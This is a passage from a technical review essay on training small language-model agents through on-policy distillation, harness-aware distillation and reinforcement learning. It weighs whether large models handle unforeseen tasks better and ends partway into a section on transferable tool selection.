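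Reinforcement learning also trains on the student's own attempts, but typically gives each attempt a single number. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common version, the student tries a task several times and attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ receives

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

If two attempts in eight succeed, every token in a successful attempt gets about +1.7 and every token in a failed one about −0.6. A sensible search in a failed attempt is therefore penalized as much as the mistake that followed it. If all eight fail, every token gets zero and the student learns nothing from the task, whereas on-policy distillation still gives feedback on every token. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, distilling a large teacher into small students this way took about a tenth of the computing time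 of reinforcement learning and gave better results.

The method teaches skills much better than facts. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) reports a controlled experiment that taught four models to combine facts they already knew in new patterns. The students answered 79.1% of questions correctly on patterns absent from their training, compared with 0.7% for students whose teacher lacked the skill. Recall of new facts improved far less and varied between models, with Gemma-2-2B reaching 33%, but this matters less for an agent that can look facts up.

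### Teaching a student to use its harness

A deployed agent keeps its harness, so a student does not need to learn anything the harness keeps providing. The harness that Choi and colleagues built only adds text to what the agent reads. At each step it gives the agent's location, what the agent is holding, the places it has visited and the number of steps left. It also warns the agent when it repeats a failed action, or when nothing new has happened for several steps (five in ALFWorld). The teacher, an 8B Qwen3 model, completed 51.5% of the ALFWorld tasks in unfamiliar rooms with the harness and 38.1% without it.

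Having the harness during ordinary distillation raised the 1.7B student's success rate only from 43.1% to 43.5%, averaged over familiar and unfamiliar rooms. Choi and colleagues attribute this to three failures of ordinary on-policy distillation. It treats every step alike, including the few where the harness changed the teacher's action. It doesn't separate the information in the harness from the ability to act on it, and a student may read that a plate is dirty and still carry it to the cabinet instead of the sink. It also accepts whatever the teacher suggests, including actions that the harness's records show to be impossible.

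Harness-Aware Distillation (HAD) begins with the student attempting a task. At each situation the student reaches, the system asks the same teacher for a response twice, once with the harness text and once with that text deleted from the history. Suppose the task is to buy a blue shirt in size M, and the harness has noted that no size is selected. With the note, the teacher selects size M. Without it, the teacher presses "buy". The student then learns to prefer the action chosen with the note, $a^+$, to the one chosen without it, $a^-$:

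$$\Delta_t=\frac{\log\pi_\theta(a^+\mid \tilde x_t,z_t)}{|a^+|}-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(a^-\mid \tilde x_t,z_t)}{|a^-|},\qquad \ell_{\mathrm{pref}}=-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_t).$$

Here $\tilde x_t$ is the history with the harness text, $z_t$ is the student's own reasoning at that step, and $|a|$ is the length of an action in tokens. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how soon the loss levels off. When the teacher takes the same action with and without the harness text, $\Delta_t$ is zero whatever the student's parameters are, so this loss affects training only at steps where the harness changes the teacher's action. The loss uses the student's own reasoning because that is what will precede its actions after training.

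Plain imitation can't provide this comparison. A teacher with the harness might choose each of two actions half the time. Without the harness, it might choose the first action three-quarters of the time, which would mean the harness information counts against that action, or only a quarter of the time, which would mean it counts in favour. The student would see the same examples in both cases, so it couldn't tell which was true.

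The harness can still lead the teacher to a bad action. A validity check therefore drops a pair if the preferred action is missing from the list of available actions, uses an object the agent isn't holding, or repeats something the harness has already reported as useless. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HAD}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{\mathrm{dist}}+\lambda\,m_t\,\ell_{\mathrm{pref}}\big],$$

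where $m_t$ is 1 for a pair that passes and 0 for one that fails, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. The first term, $\ell_{\mathrm{dist}}$, is ordinary fine-tuning on the response the teacher writes at the student's situation, in place of the reverse divergence. Both terms need only text from the teacher. The check can't catch an action that is possible but pointless, and a rejected action still enters through $\ell_{\mathrm{dist}}$.

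HAD raised the 1.7B student's average on ALFWorld to 57.4%. The average was 50.8% without the validity check, and 52.4% when the student only imitated the preferred action without contrasting it with another. HAD queries the teacher twice as often as the other methods, but doubling the queries for two of those methods brought them to only about 47%.

The table shows results with the harness on. The third column shows the best score from four other forms of on-policy distillation. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, and ScienceWorld, a game of elementary science experiments, the student had 0.6B parameters and the teacher had 30B, of which 3B were active.

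| Test (success, %) | Untrained student | Best other method | HAD | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar rooms | 9.7 | 47.0 | 63.4 | 51.5 |
| ALFWorld, familiar rooms | 20.7 | 41.4 | 51.4 | 50.0 |
| WebShop | 9.8 | 19.0 | 19.6 | 18.8 |
| ScienceWorld | 3.4 | 8.1 | 9.4 | 20.1 |
| ALFWorld with Gemma 4 models, unfamiliar | 14.9 | 32.1 | 37.3 | 51.5 |
| ALFWorld with Gemma 4 models, familiar | 18.6 | 34.3 | 36.4 | 49.3 |

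The clear win is on ALFWorld with the Qwen3 models. On WebShop the lead over the next method was three shopping goals out of 500, although HAD did better on a score that gives partial credit (47.2 against 43.9). On ScienceWorld the lead was two tasks out of 149, and the student completed fewer than half as many tasks as its teacher. The 1.7B student beat its 8B teacher on ALFWorld, but the teacher had never trained on the game, while the student practised on tasks from a pool of 3,553. The teacher is also a small model, so this comparison can't show that the student acquired a large model's competence.

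### Avoiding loops and getting out of them

Choi and colleagues measured how often each ALFWorld agent avoided stalls and repeated failures altogether, and how often it escaped when it did stall. The untrained student avoided both in 20.4% of its attempts. The ordinary forms of on-policy distillation raised this to between 60% and 64%, about the teacher's level, and HAD raised it to 75.9%.

Escaping stalls was harder to teach. The untrained student escaped 46.8% of its stalls, and students trained with the four ordinary methods escaped between 18.8% and 50.0%. The teacher escaped only 47.0%, which probably explains much of this, since a student can't learn much about recovery from a teacher that is no better at it. The HAD student escaped 59.7%. In the task with the cup, it too started repeating itself, but after the harness reported five steps without anything new, the student took the cup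 back out of the microwave. Once the harness showed that the student was holding the cup, the student heated it and finished the task.

This skill depends on the harness. Without it, the HAD student's success in unfamiliar rooms fell from 63.4% to 40.3%. Removing only the warnings about failures and stalls lowered success to 56.0%, while removing only the information about places, objects and steps lowered it to 37.3%. The student had perhaps learned to notice some of its own failures, but it still relied on the harness to track the state of the world. A text game can report its state exactly, but a company's private booking system might not, and someone would have to write the software that tracks it. The experiments didn't include tool-calling or software agents, where such tracking is harder.

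### When the teacher's advice gets worse

On-policy distillation depends on the teacher giving good advice wherever the student ends up. *SOD* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that this advice is often unreliable when the student uses tools. In ordinary written reasoning, a student drifts away from its teacher gradually, but a bad call to a Python interpreter suddenly puts a wrong result or an error message into the history, and the next step builds on it. In 800 sampled trajectories, the gap between student and teacher widened sharply as tool errors accumulated, and the teacher's predictions became less certain and more erratic. Ordinary on-policy distillation gives these late, unreliable predictions the same weight as the early ones.

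SOD, short for step-wise on-policy distillation, measures the gap at each step and turns the teacher down where it is large. If $d_k$ is the average absolute difference between the student's and teacher's log-probabilities for the tokens written in step $k$, the weight on that step is

$$w_k=\min\left(\frac{d_1+\epsilon}{d_k+\epsilon},\;1+\delta\right).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and $\delta$ limits how far the weight can rise above 1. A step where the gap is four times as large as in the first step gets about a quarter of the weight. If the student recovers, the gap shrinks and the weight goes back up. SOD adds this to the GRPO loss, so the student also gets a reward for correct answers.

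The teacher was a 4B model already trained by reinforcement learning to use Python. It scored 61.6% on average across two years of the AIME mathematics competition, a set of graduate-level science questions and a programming test. The scores below are averages across the same tests.

| Training | 0.6B student | 1.7B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2 | 17.1 |
| Copying trajectories | 9.0 | 25.9 |
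| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 11.3 | 25.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 20.0 | 36.3 |
| SOD | 24.2 | 43.0 |

The abstract's "up to 20.86%" improvement is relative, and for the 0.6B student it is about four points. Ordinary on-policy distillation had already produced most of that gain. Still, a 0.6B model that solves 26% of AIME 2025 problems on an average try is a striking result, and copying about 3,000 example trajectories left a model of that size worse than it started. The ranking differed on science questions, where reinforcement learning beat ordinary on-policy distillation at both model sizes.

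The 1.7B student averaged 31.9% when training ignored the teacher entirely after the student's first tool error, compared with 34.7% when all steps were weighted equally. Much of the teacher's advice after an error is evidently still useful, including advice on how to recover.

Under ordinary on-policy distillation, the 0.6B student did worse with a 14B teacher than with a 4B teacher. Strong teachers sometimes have the same effect when students copy their text. With SOD, the larger teacher helped. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* proposes two conditions for distillation to work, and they fit this pattern. The student and teacher need compatible ways of thinking, and the teacher needs abilities that the student hasn't already encountered in training.

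### When success is too rare to reward

The 0.6B student performed slightly worse after GRPO than with no training. Zhong and colleagues report that its outputs lost variety during training and that it eventually stopped using tools across multiple steps. A weak model that rarely gets an answer right after calling a tool has few successes to learn from.

*Compositional Skill Acquisition in Agentic Pipelines via Reinforcement Learning and Knowledge Distillation*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, compared reinforcement learning with distillation on 100 agentic coding tasks in four categories. Reinforcement learning raised small models' success rate from 0 to 100% on recovering from errors, and from 67% to 100% on adding features across several files. It scored zero on tool and API tasks, where the untrained model almost never succeeded. Distillation solved that category and had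 the best overall result, an improvement of 62 percentage points on held-out tasks. However, the two methods failed on different categories, and the paper recommends using distillation first, so that the model has some successes, and then reinforcement learning.

That order makes sense given how GRPO works, but error recovery also began at zero, and reinforcement learning raised it to 100%. A model that scores zero on a test may still succeed occasionally when it tries a task many times, and one success in a group is enough to start learning. The jumps to exactly 100% may also rest on very few test tasks, since the 100 tasks are spread over four categories.

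Another way to train a student that rarely succeeds is to use the teacher to make the reward more informative. *MENTOR* (Choi, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave students credit for matching the teacher's answer, using the same set of tools as the teacher, and making no invalid calls. The teacher had 235B parameters and the students had 1.5B to 8B. The students trained on mathematics problems with Python and were then tested with other tools, which is a harder test of transfer than the one Kang and colleagues used.

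The 7B student, from the older Qwen2.5 family, improved from 21.9% to 31.4% on a broad test of function calling. Copying the teacher's trajectories left it at 21.8%. But reinforcement learning with a plain reward for correct answers alone reached 30.9%, so the teacher's guidance added only half a point. The guidance added more on factual questions with a search tool, where the student scored 12.2% before training, 18.1% after training with the plain reward and 21.2% with the guided one. The two newer Qwen3 students gained less than two points on either test. Practice with one tool can evidently help with others, though in this experiment it mainly helped a model that had been poor at calling tools.

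The results depended heavily on what the reward covered. When Choi, Song and colleagues rewarded the 7B student for correct answers and valid tool calls but not for its choice of tools, its invalid calls fell almost to zero. But it also learned to use tools less, and its score with the search tool dropped to 8.4%, lower than before training.

### How developers used distillation in 2026

Hugging Face found that when developers of leading open models used on-policy distillation in 2026, the teachers were usually the same size as the student rather than larger. A developer makes several copies of one base model and trains each by reinforcement learning in a single field, such as mathematics, code or web search. The final model, the student, then attempts tasks from all the fields, and the specialist in each field scores the student's tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the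 report on NVIDIA's flagship open model, each describe more than ten such specialists.

The reason is that reinforcement learning in many fields at once becomes unwieldy. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, each field supplies only a small part of every training batch, so the model learns less from it. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Nathan Lambert and Finbarr Timbers, who both worked on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, add that separate teams can build specialists in parallel. They also say that NVIDIA had trouble combining specialists with very different training histories, probably because the student's attempts were unlike what those specialists had seen in training.

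Not every developer uses on-policy distillation. Lambert and Timbers point out that Microsoft merged its specialists by fine-tuning on their text, and that the report on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 doesn't mention the method. NVIDIA used it for only one of its next two models, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Its advantage over copying may be modest when teachers and student share a base model. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) found that, in this case, four merging methods recovered the specialists' gains to within five percentage points of one another. The methods differed more with 8B teachers and a 1.7B student. Copying recovered more of the teachers' skill on the trained tasks, while on-policy distillation lost less on other tasks. A developer who cares about unfamiliar tasks might reasonably prefer on-policy distillation.

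Developers also still train models on text from stronger ones, but how much this contributes to the finished model is disputed. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that it mainly serves as the start of a long training process. A developer entering a new field collects prompts, gets a leading model's answers and fine-tunes on them, which gives later reinforcement learning something to build on. The developer then runs more rounds of generating and filtering data, followed by extensive reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks the copied data accounts for a shrinking share of final performance as that last stage grows. He adds that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model, much as DeepSeek-V3.2 taught command-line work better than Claude did.

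This is an experienced practitioner's judgement, without measurements of how much each stage contributes. It concerns very large open models whose developers can afford extensive reinforcement learning. Developers of the smallest agents may have less choice, because the 0.6B student in the SOD experiments made no progress with reinforcement learning alone and got most of its improvement from a teacher.

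## The argument that large models cope better with unforeseen tasks

Students that learned from a teacher's trajectories or corrections practised jobs that their developers had chosen in advance, such as answering questions from Wikipedia or heating a cup in a text game. Someone can grant that small models learn such jobs well and still prefer large models for agents. The argument for large models concerns the jobs nobody chose, and it has four steps:

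1. Developers train a model on tasks they can list and whose results they can check.
2. Distillation passes on a teacher's behaviour only where there is training data.
3. A small model has fewer parameters, so after learning the trained tasks it has less room for everything else.
4. Custom tasks, such as one company's private workflow, draw on everything else.

If all four steps hold, a small model that matches a large one on tasks seen in training will fall further behind it as tasks become less familiar.

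Different writers have supplied different parts of this argument. Fu, Peng and colleagues gave an early version of the third step in *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*. They hypothesized that models above roughly 100B parameters have enough power for a wide range of tasks, and proposed concentrating a small model's ability on a single task.

Miessler (2026), in *Why I Believe in SOTA Models Over Custom Ones* ("SOTA" means state of the art), argues for the fourth step. A smarter and more experienced person is better even at work that looks specialised, such as labelling emails and handling security alerts, and Miessler expects the same of models. This argument applies to narrow models as much as to small ones. Miessler predicts that companies will use general models that keep getting cheaper, including smaller ones supplied with the right context.

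Nakrani, in an online book for practitioners, writes that a narrow small model "fails harder on the truly novel case", because a leading large model has probably been trained on something similar. On this explanation, the large model's advantage comes from the breadth of its training, and its size may have little to do with it.

Some advocates of small models accept much of this. Salesforce's *The Ever-Growing Power of Small Models* concedes that "there's no substitute for hundreds of billions of parameters" in a model that must serve everyone, but says businesses rarely need one. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* recommends small models by default, but prefers a large one for safety-critical judgements on inputs that differ a lot from the training data.

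### An illustrative calculation

Invented numbers show how much the mix of tasks matters. Suppose training covers a share $c$ of the tasks that a user brings. A small model succeeds on 90% of the covered tasks and 30% of the others, and a large model on 92% and 70%. Their overall success rates are

$$S_{\mathrm{small}}=0.90c+0.30(1-c),\qquad S_{\mathrm{large}}=0.92c+0.70(1-c).$$

| Share of tasks covered by training | Small model | Large model | Gap in points |
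|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 92% | 2 |
| 90% | 84% | 90% | 6 |
| 40% | 54% | 79% | 25 |

A benchmark of mostly familiar tasks would correctly show the two models nearly level, while a company with unusual software would, also correctly, see a gap of 25 points.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumed success rates of 30% and 70%. If the large model's success rate also fell by 60 points outside its training, to 32%, the gap would stay at two points whatever the mix of familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Supporting the argument therefore requires evidence that small models' success rates fall more than large models' when tasks become unfamiliar, which a higher average score for large models doesn't establish.

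### What training covers

The argument's first step describes current practice well. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, by Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple (2026), describes 458,752 generated practice tasks for agents, each with a program that checks whether the agent succeeded. Even at that scale, every instruction states its goal unambiguously, and no training task involves asking the user a question or combining two apps. Actual requests are often vague, and many involve several apps.

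The second step is too strong as stated. The training data determine what a student practises, but practice can carry over to other tasks. Students in the MENTOR experiments practised mathematics with Python and then got better at calling other functions. The agents that Szot and colleagues trained on single-app tasks also generalised to tests that require several apps. The argument therefore depends on how far practice carries over, and whether it carries over less far in a small model.

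### How much fits into a small model

In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on controlled sets of facts, each a triple such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.), and found that a model can hold at most about two bits of knowledge per parameter. One bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A 7B model can therefore hold about 14 billion bits, which by their estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. By the same rule, DeepSeek-R1's 671B parameters could hold about 1.3 trillion bits.

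That figure assumes training that repeats each fact often enough, so small models may store less in practice. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tested existing models on 1,400 questions, ranging from famous facts to the founding years of obscure museums. Among 93 open models with known sizes, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. In mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted accuracy better than active parameters did.

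Part of this link with size comes from how Li chose the questions. Li used six models, mostly in order of size, to sort the questions by difficulty, and dropped any that a weaker model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong. This filter favours larger models, but it's unlikely to explain the whole pattern, which holds across 19 developers and a ten-thousandfold range of sizes.

An agent can look up facts it lacks, but it must then use what it reads well, and there is evidence that this takes fewer parameters than memorizing the facts. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) measured how many weights they could remove from models of up to 33B parameters before accuracy fell by 5% of its original value.

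| What the model had to do | Share of weights they could remove |
|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 30–40% |
| Answer with the evidence in its context | 50–60% |
| Follow made-up evidence that contradicts its memory | 70% |
| Learn a simple rule from examples in its context | 60% |

They found the same pattern among models trained separately at different sizes. The search experiments with a 1.7B student also fit this pattern, since an untuned model of that size did well once it had the teacher's evidence in its context.

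This is encouraging for small agents, because they also receive tool documentation and error messages in their context. But Jin and colleagues tested single answers, which are much easier than long tasks in which each action depends on the last result. Their models were also fairly large. Removing 60% of a 33B model's parameters leaves about 13B, so the study doesn't show that a 1B model uses information in its context equally well.

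Facts are also only a small part of what a custom task requires. No model, however large, has memorised the rules of a company's private booking system. A large model can have an advantage there only if it has learned something related, such as how to work with other badly documented systems. So for unforeseen tasks, a model's capacity for uncommon skills matters more than its capacity for facts.

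### Why small models miss rare skills

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied this directly. They began with a simplified network that they could analyse exactly. It has room for $N$ features (learned patterns that help with a task), and at its best it keeps the $N$ features that reduce the average error most. The value of feature $j$ for task $k$ is

$$u_{k,j}=\pi_k\lambda_{k,j},$$

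where $\pi_k$ is the share of the data that comes from task $k$, and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is how much the feature matters for that task.

Suppose one task makes up 99% of the data and another makes up 1%, and each task's features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. If a feature's value is its importance multiplied by its task's share of the data, the rare task's best feature has a value of 0.01. Nine of the common task's features have higher values, and the lowest of these is 0.99/81, or about 0.012. A network with room for nine features therefore learns nothing about the rare task, while one with room for ten learns its first feature. The smaller network could have learned the rare task if it had trained on nothing else, but here the common task's features take all the room. If the rare task made up 3% of the data, room for six features would be enough.

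According to the analysis, this happens because the common examples in training undo a small network's adjustment to a rare example before the next rare one arrives. A larger network soon learns the common tasks well enough that they cause only weak adjustments, so it retains what it learned from the rare example.

Huang and colleagues then tested the idea by training language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text. They mixed in an artificial task, such as comparing two tokens according to a hidden order, at rates from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. The larger models learned the task at rates where the smaller ones failed, and they solved examples they hadn't seen. When the same number of examples arrived in widely spaced clumps, the models learned the task less well, which supports the explanation about forgetting.

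This experiment gives the third step its best support of any work on capacity. However, its largest model had 4B parameters, which is small by the usual definition, and the difference between 8B and 800B could be much smaller than the differences it found. The tasks were also rare in the training data, whereas an unforeseen task may not appear there at all. Capacity probably helps with a new task mainly when the task resembles something rare that the larger model learned.

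Huang and colleagues add that it may be cheaper to teach a rare task by including more examples of it than by building a larger model. This is an effective remedy for developers of small models, but only for tasks they know about, which is the limitation in the first step of the argument.

### NVIDIA's case for small models

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a position paper from NVIDIA researchers, responds to the broader objection that a large model will beat a small one of the same generation on every language task, however narrow. The paper calls this the most commonly cited reason for rejecting small models. The argument from unforeseen tasks is much narrower, since it could hold even if small models matched large ones on the tasks they were trained for. Several of the paper's replies therefore work better against the broader objection.

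Its best point is that agents may rarely meet unforeseen tasks, because their software uses long prompts and fixed output formats to confine the model to a small part of what it can do. A small model trained on those prompts and formats may therefore be all that the agent needs. In the invented example, this would mean that $c$ is usually close to 1. A gap of two to six points could then be worth accepting for a model that costs at most a tenth as much to run. Miessler's counterargument is that even a job that looks narrow sometimes needs general knowledge. Neither side gives a count of how often that happens in deployed agents.

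The paper also proposes fine-tuning a small model until it is reliable enough for its task. This works once someone has encountered the task, and developers can keep adding new tasks by recording what a deployed agent is asked to do and training on those records. This would help a company that repeats the same unusual workflow every day, but not someone whose unusual requests differ each time.

Another reply is that small models cost less to run, so they can reason for longer. Extra reasoning helps when a model can work out the answer, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. Li compared 30 models with and without extended reasoning and found an average gain of only 2.3 points on the factual questions, with no benefit on the most obscure ones. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, also expects larger models to gain more from extra reasoning when both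 have the same growing budget, because small models may lose track of a long text or miss complex patterns. Erdil offered no measurements to support this forecast.

The paper also argues that agents break complex jobs into simple pieces, which leaves little need for broad understanding. But on a new task, deciding how to break up the job is often the hard part. If a developer does this in advance, the task has been anticipated, and if a large model does it, the system still includes a large model. The paper recommends mixing models of different sizes when a job needs general conversation or reasoning, so it isn't claiming that a small model can handle everything alone.

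Scaling studies usually compare models with the same architecture, and the paper points out that small models can do better with architectures designed for their size. This reply is less relevant, because such architectures would raise a small model's scores but wouldn't necessarily make them drop less on unfamiliar tasks.

### The cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has popularised a more ambitious idea, the "cognitive core". This would be a model of perhaps a billion parameters that can reason and use tools but stores little encyclopedic knowledge, and looks up facts it lacks. Karpathy thinks current models are so large mainly because they memorise huge amounts of poor web text. Large models still have to come first, because developers need them to turn that text into better training material.

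Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, explains the appeal of small models. A model that uses parameters to store the order of the kings of England wastes computation when someone asks which email in their inbox is most important. Searching for a summary on the rare occasions when such a fact matters would be much more efficient, and a phone could run the smaller model all day at almost no cost.

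But Goedecke doubts that anyone can neatly separate reasoning from knowledge. People learn techniques from concrete examples and only later apply them more generally, so a model without the examples might lose the techniques too. Good reasoning may also need broad concepts that don't fit in a small model. Goedecke cites interpretability research from Anthropic in which a small model had a recognisable pattern of neurons for dogs, while a large one also had patterns for wider concepts such as animals and pets. There is also a commercial doubt, because users still prefer the much better large models even though small models now surpass GPT-3.5, which people once thought would be transformative on a phone.

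The pruning results give some support to the idea of a cognitive core, because a model can lose many facts before it loses the ability to use its context. The results on rare skills are evidence against it, at least for training on ordinary web text, where common material crowds out uncommon skills as well as facts. Cleaner training data might reduce this problem, as Karpathy hopes, but someone would still have to decide which skills to keep.

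A cognitive core also has to detect when it lacks information, and the 1.7B student in the search experiments did this badly.

### Small models catch up with earlier large ones

The other main argument for small models is their rate of progress. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured it with a quantity they call capability density:

$$\rho=\frac{\hat N}{N}.$$

A model's density is $\hat N / N$, where $N$ is its actual number of parameters and $\hat N$ is the number that a fixed reference design would need for the same benchmark scores. A 2B model that performs like a 6B reference model has a density of 3. Across 29 open base models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released four months after Mistral-7B, roughly matched it with about a third of the parameters. If the trend continued for a year, density would rise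 about twelvefold, and a 7B model would match one of roughly 85B from the year before.

For a fixed job, this is a strong argument for waiting, because if a large model can do the job today, a small one may be able to do it soon. But the trend comes from comparing models released at different times. Large models are improving too, so the trend alone doesn't show that the gap between small and large models released at the same time is closing.

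The result also depends on what the benchmarks measure. Xiao and colleagues used five well-known public tests of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, all of which developers could prepare for. Among open models of the same size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by about two percentage points a month. Scores on Li's questions about obscure facts rose by only 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, whereas the density trend would predict about 1.3.

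Li explains the difference by distinguishing facts, which a model has to store one by one, from procedures such as reasoning and tool use, which better training can fit into fewer parameters. If this is right, small models should keep improving as agents even without learning more facts. The explanation does not settle whether the ability to handle unfamiliar procedures can be compressed as well as the ability to carry out the familiar ones that benchmarks test.

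Leading developers also made their models smaller for a while. Erdil estimated that the best commercial models shrank nearly tenfold between GPT-4, at about 1.8 trillion parameters, and late 2024, even as they improved. Erdil expected sizes to grow again, and Li's estimates suggest that they did. Li estimated from the number of facts GPT-5.5 can recall that it has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 15 trillion.

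### Breadth of training as the cause

Large general models are usually trained on many more kinds of task than small fine-tuned ones. This broader training, rather than size, could account for much of their advantage on tasks that look new.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a large model and a small one each succeed on 30% of the tasks they weren't trained on, and that the large model succeeds on 92% of the tasks it was trained on. If the large model's developers happened to train it on 65% of the tasks that the small model's developers left out, it would succeed on about 70% of those left-out tasks ($0.65\times92\%+0.35\times30\%$). Someone who knew only what the small model had trained on would wrongly conclude that the large one was better at handling unforeseen tasks.

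Szot and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence that breadth matters. They had a language model write 64 apps with 10,472 functions between them, recorded a stronger model, GLM-5.2, solving tasks in them, and trained 849 students of four sizes on different selections of the recordings. The number of training tasks was

$$N=A\cdot T\cdot S,$$

where $A$ is the number of apps, $T$ the number of tasks per app, and $S$ the number of different databases for each task. A developer who can afford 1,024 tasks could, for example, use 64 apps with 16 tasks each or 8 apps with 128 tasks each.

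The test benchmarks used tools that didn't appear in training. As the number of training tasks grew, adding apps became more useful than adding tasks within the same apps. Repeating a task with different data also became more useful than writing a new one. A formula that included the mix of apps, tasks and databases predicted the scores of the most expensive training runs with an average error of about 0.03 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.17 for a formula that only counted tasks.

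Agents trained on this material beat agents trained on an earlier large collection from NVIDIA by 30.5 percentage points on average across three benchmarks. Some of that difference may come from the quality of the material, because the new apps are working programs, while a language model made up the tool replies in the earlier collection. Comparisons between different mixes of the new material are better evidence of the effect of breadth.

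Other work has produced large gains in small models. In *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025), training in many simulated environments raised a 4B model's score from 6.7 to 38.4 on the agent tasks in ACEBench-zh, a Chinese-language test that differed from its training. *Agent-World* (2026) also attributes good generalisation to the diversity and quality of the training environments. Its 8B agent scored 61.8% on τ²-Bench, a test of simulated customer service, but only 8.9% on the harder MCP-Mark. Broad training therefore still leaves a small model weak on some kinds of tool use.

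If broader training raised the small model's success on uncovered tasks from 30% to 60% in the invented example, its overall score at $c=0.4$ would rise from 54% to 72%, against the large model's 79%. But this calculation holds the large model's score fixed, and large models can benefit from broader training too. In the experiments by Szot and colleagues, the better mix of tasks helped at every model size. Broader training can close the gap only if it helps small models more than large ones.

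### What each side predicts

Both explanations predict that a small model fine-tuned for a few tasks will perform worse on an unfamiliar task, and that its performance will drop more than a large general model's. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to give small and large models from the same family the same broad training.

If size is the main cause, the gap between those models should be wider on new tools than on trained tasks, and wider still on tasks that nobody anticipated. Access to search should narrow the gap where models lack facts, but much of it should remain where a task needs an uncommon skill. Small models' scores should also drop more on private benchmarks than those of large models with the same date and similar training.

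If large models handle unforeseen tasks better mainly because their training is broader, then small and large models given the same training should differ about as much on new tasks as on familiar ones. Training a small agent in more kinds of environment should help it with new tools more than adding parameters would. A large model with narrow training should also do badly on private benchmarks.

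NVIDIA's position leads to a separate prediction about how people use agents. Records from deployed agents should show that most calls are repetitive, and that a system built mainly from small models can match a large model at much lower cost by calling a large model only occasionally. This could be true even if large models are much better at the few tasks that aren't repetitive.

Model size and breadth of training could also both matter. Training on more kinds of environments would then help small models with new tasks at first, but their improvement would level off sooner than that of large models.

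## Choosing tools from catalogues not seen in training

An agent has to find a tool before it can call one. Some public catalogues list more than ten thousand tools, companies add private ones, and a model's context can't hold so many descriptions. Finding the right tools is a convenient test of transfer because researchers can train a model on one catalogue and test it on the same job with another. *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (Zhou, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3 models of 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters.

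### Plan, retrieve, select

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight from San Francisco to New York and find a hotel there. The usual approach is to run a retriever, a search program that ranks every tool by how well its description matches the request. BM25, the retriever used in training, scores a description by the words it shares with the query and gives rarer words more weight. But a ranking doesn't determine which tools the task needs, and the words about hotels make it harder to find a flight tool.

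In the workflow that Zhou and colleagues used, the model first splits the request into substeps, here "find a flight from San Francisco to New York" and "find a hotel in New York". BM25 then searches the catalogue once for each substep and returns at most 15 tools. Finally, the model reads the descriptions of these tools and selects one tool per substep. It is never given more than 15 tools at once, however large the catalogue is. The workflow assumes that each substep needs exactly one tool and that no substep depends on another's result. A request for a hotel near whichever airport the flight lands at would break the second assumption.

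The training catalogue, ToolBench G3, has 1,419 tools and 21,361 training requests, each with a list of correct tools. The teacher was Llama-4-Maverick, an open model from Meta with 402B parameters, 17B of them active. Maverick split each request into substeps to match the correct tools, then wrote reasoning for the plan and for each tool selection. This gave about 58,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning. Because Maverick was given the correct tools, the student models learned from better examples than it would have produced without them.

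Reinforcement learning (GRPO) followed, with a separate reward for each stage. The reward for a plan depends on what the retriever finds with it. Let $N$ be the number of correct tools and $n$ the number of substeps. A substep counts as matched if its search results contain a correct tool that no earlier substep has claimed. If $m$ substeps are matched, and the correct tool for matched substep $i$ appears at rank $\rho_i$, then

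$$P=\frac{m}{n},\qquad R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{\rho_i},\qquad r_{\mathrm{plan}}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

$P$ falls when the plan contains useless substeps, and $R$ falls when it misses a tool or finds one far down the list. If the flight tool ranks first in its search and the hotel tool ranks second in its own, $P$ is 1, $R$ is 0.75 and the reward is 0.86. Adding a useless substep about the weather lowers the reward to 0.71. If the model doesn't split the request and its one search ranks the flight tool first, the reward is 0.67, because no substep covers the hotel.

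The reward for a selection is 1 if the model picks exactly the correct tool and 0 otherwise. Computing either reward requires only a list of correct tools, so nobody has to write example plans.

### Results on the training catalogue

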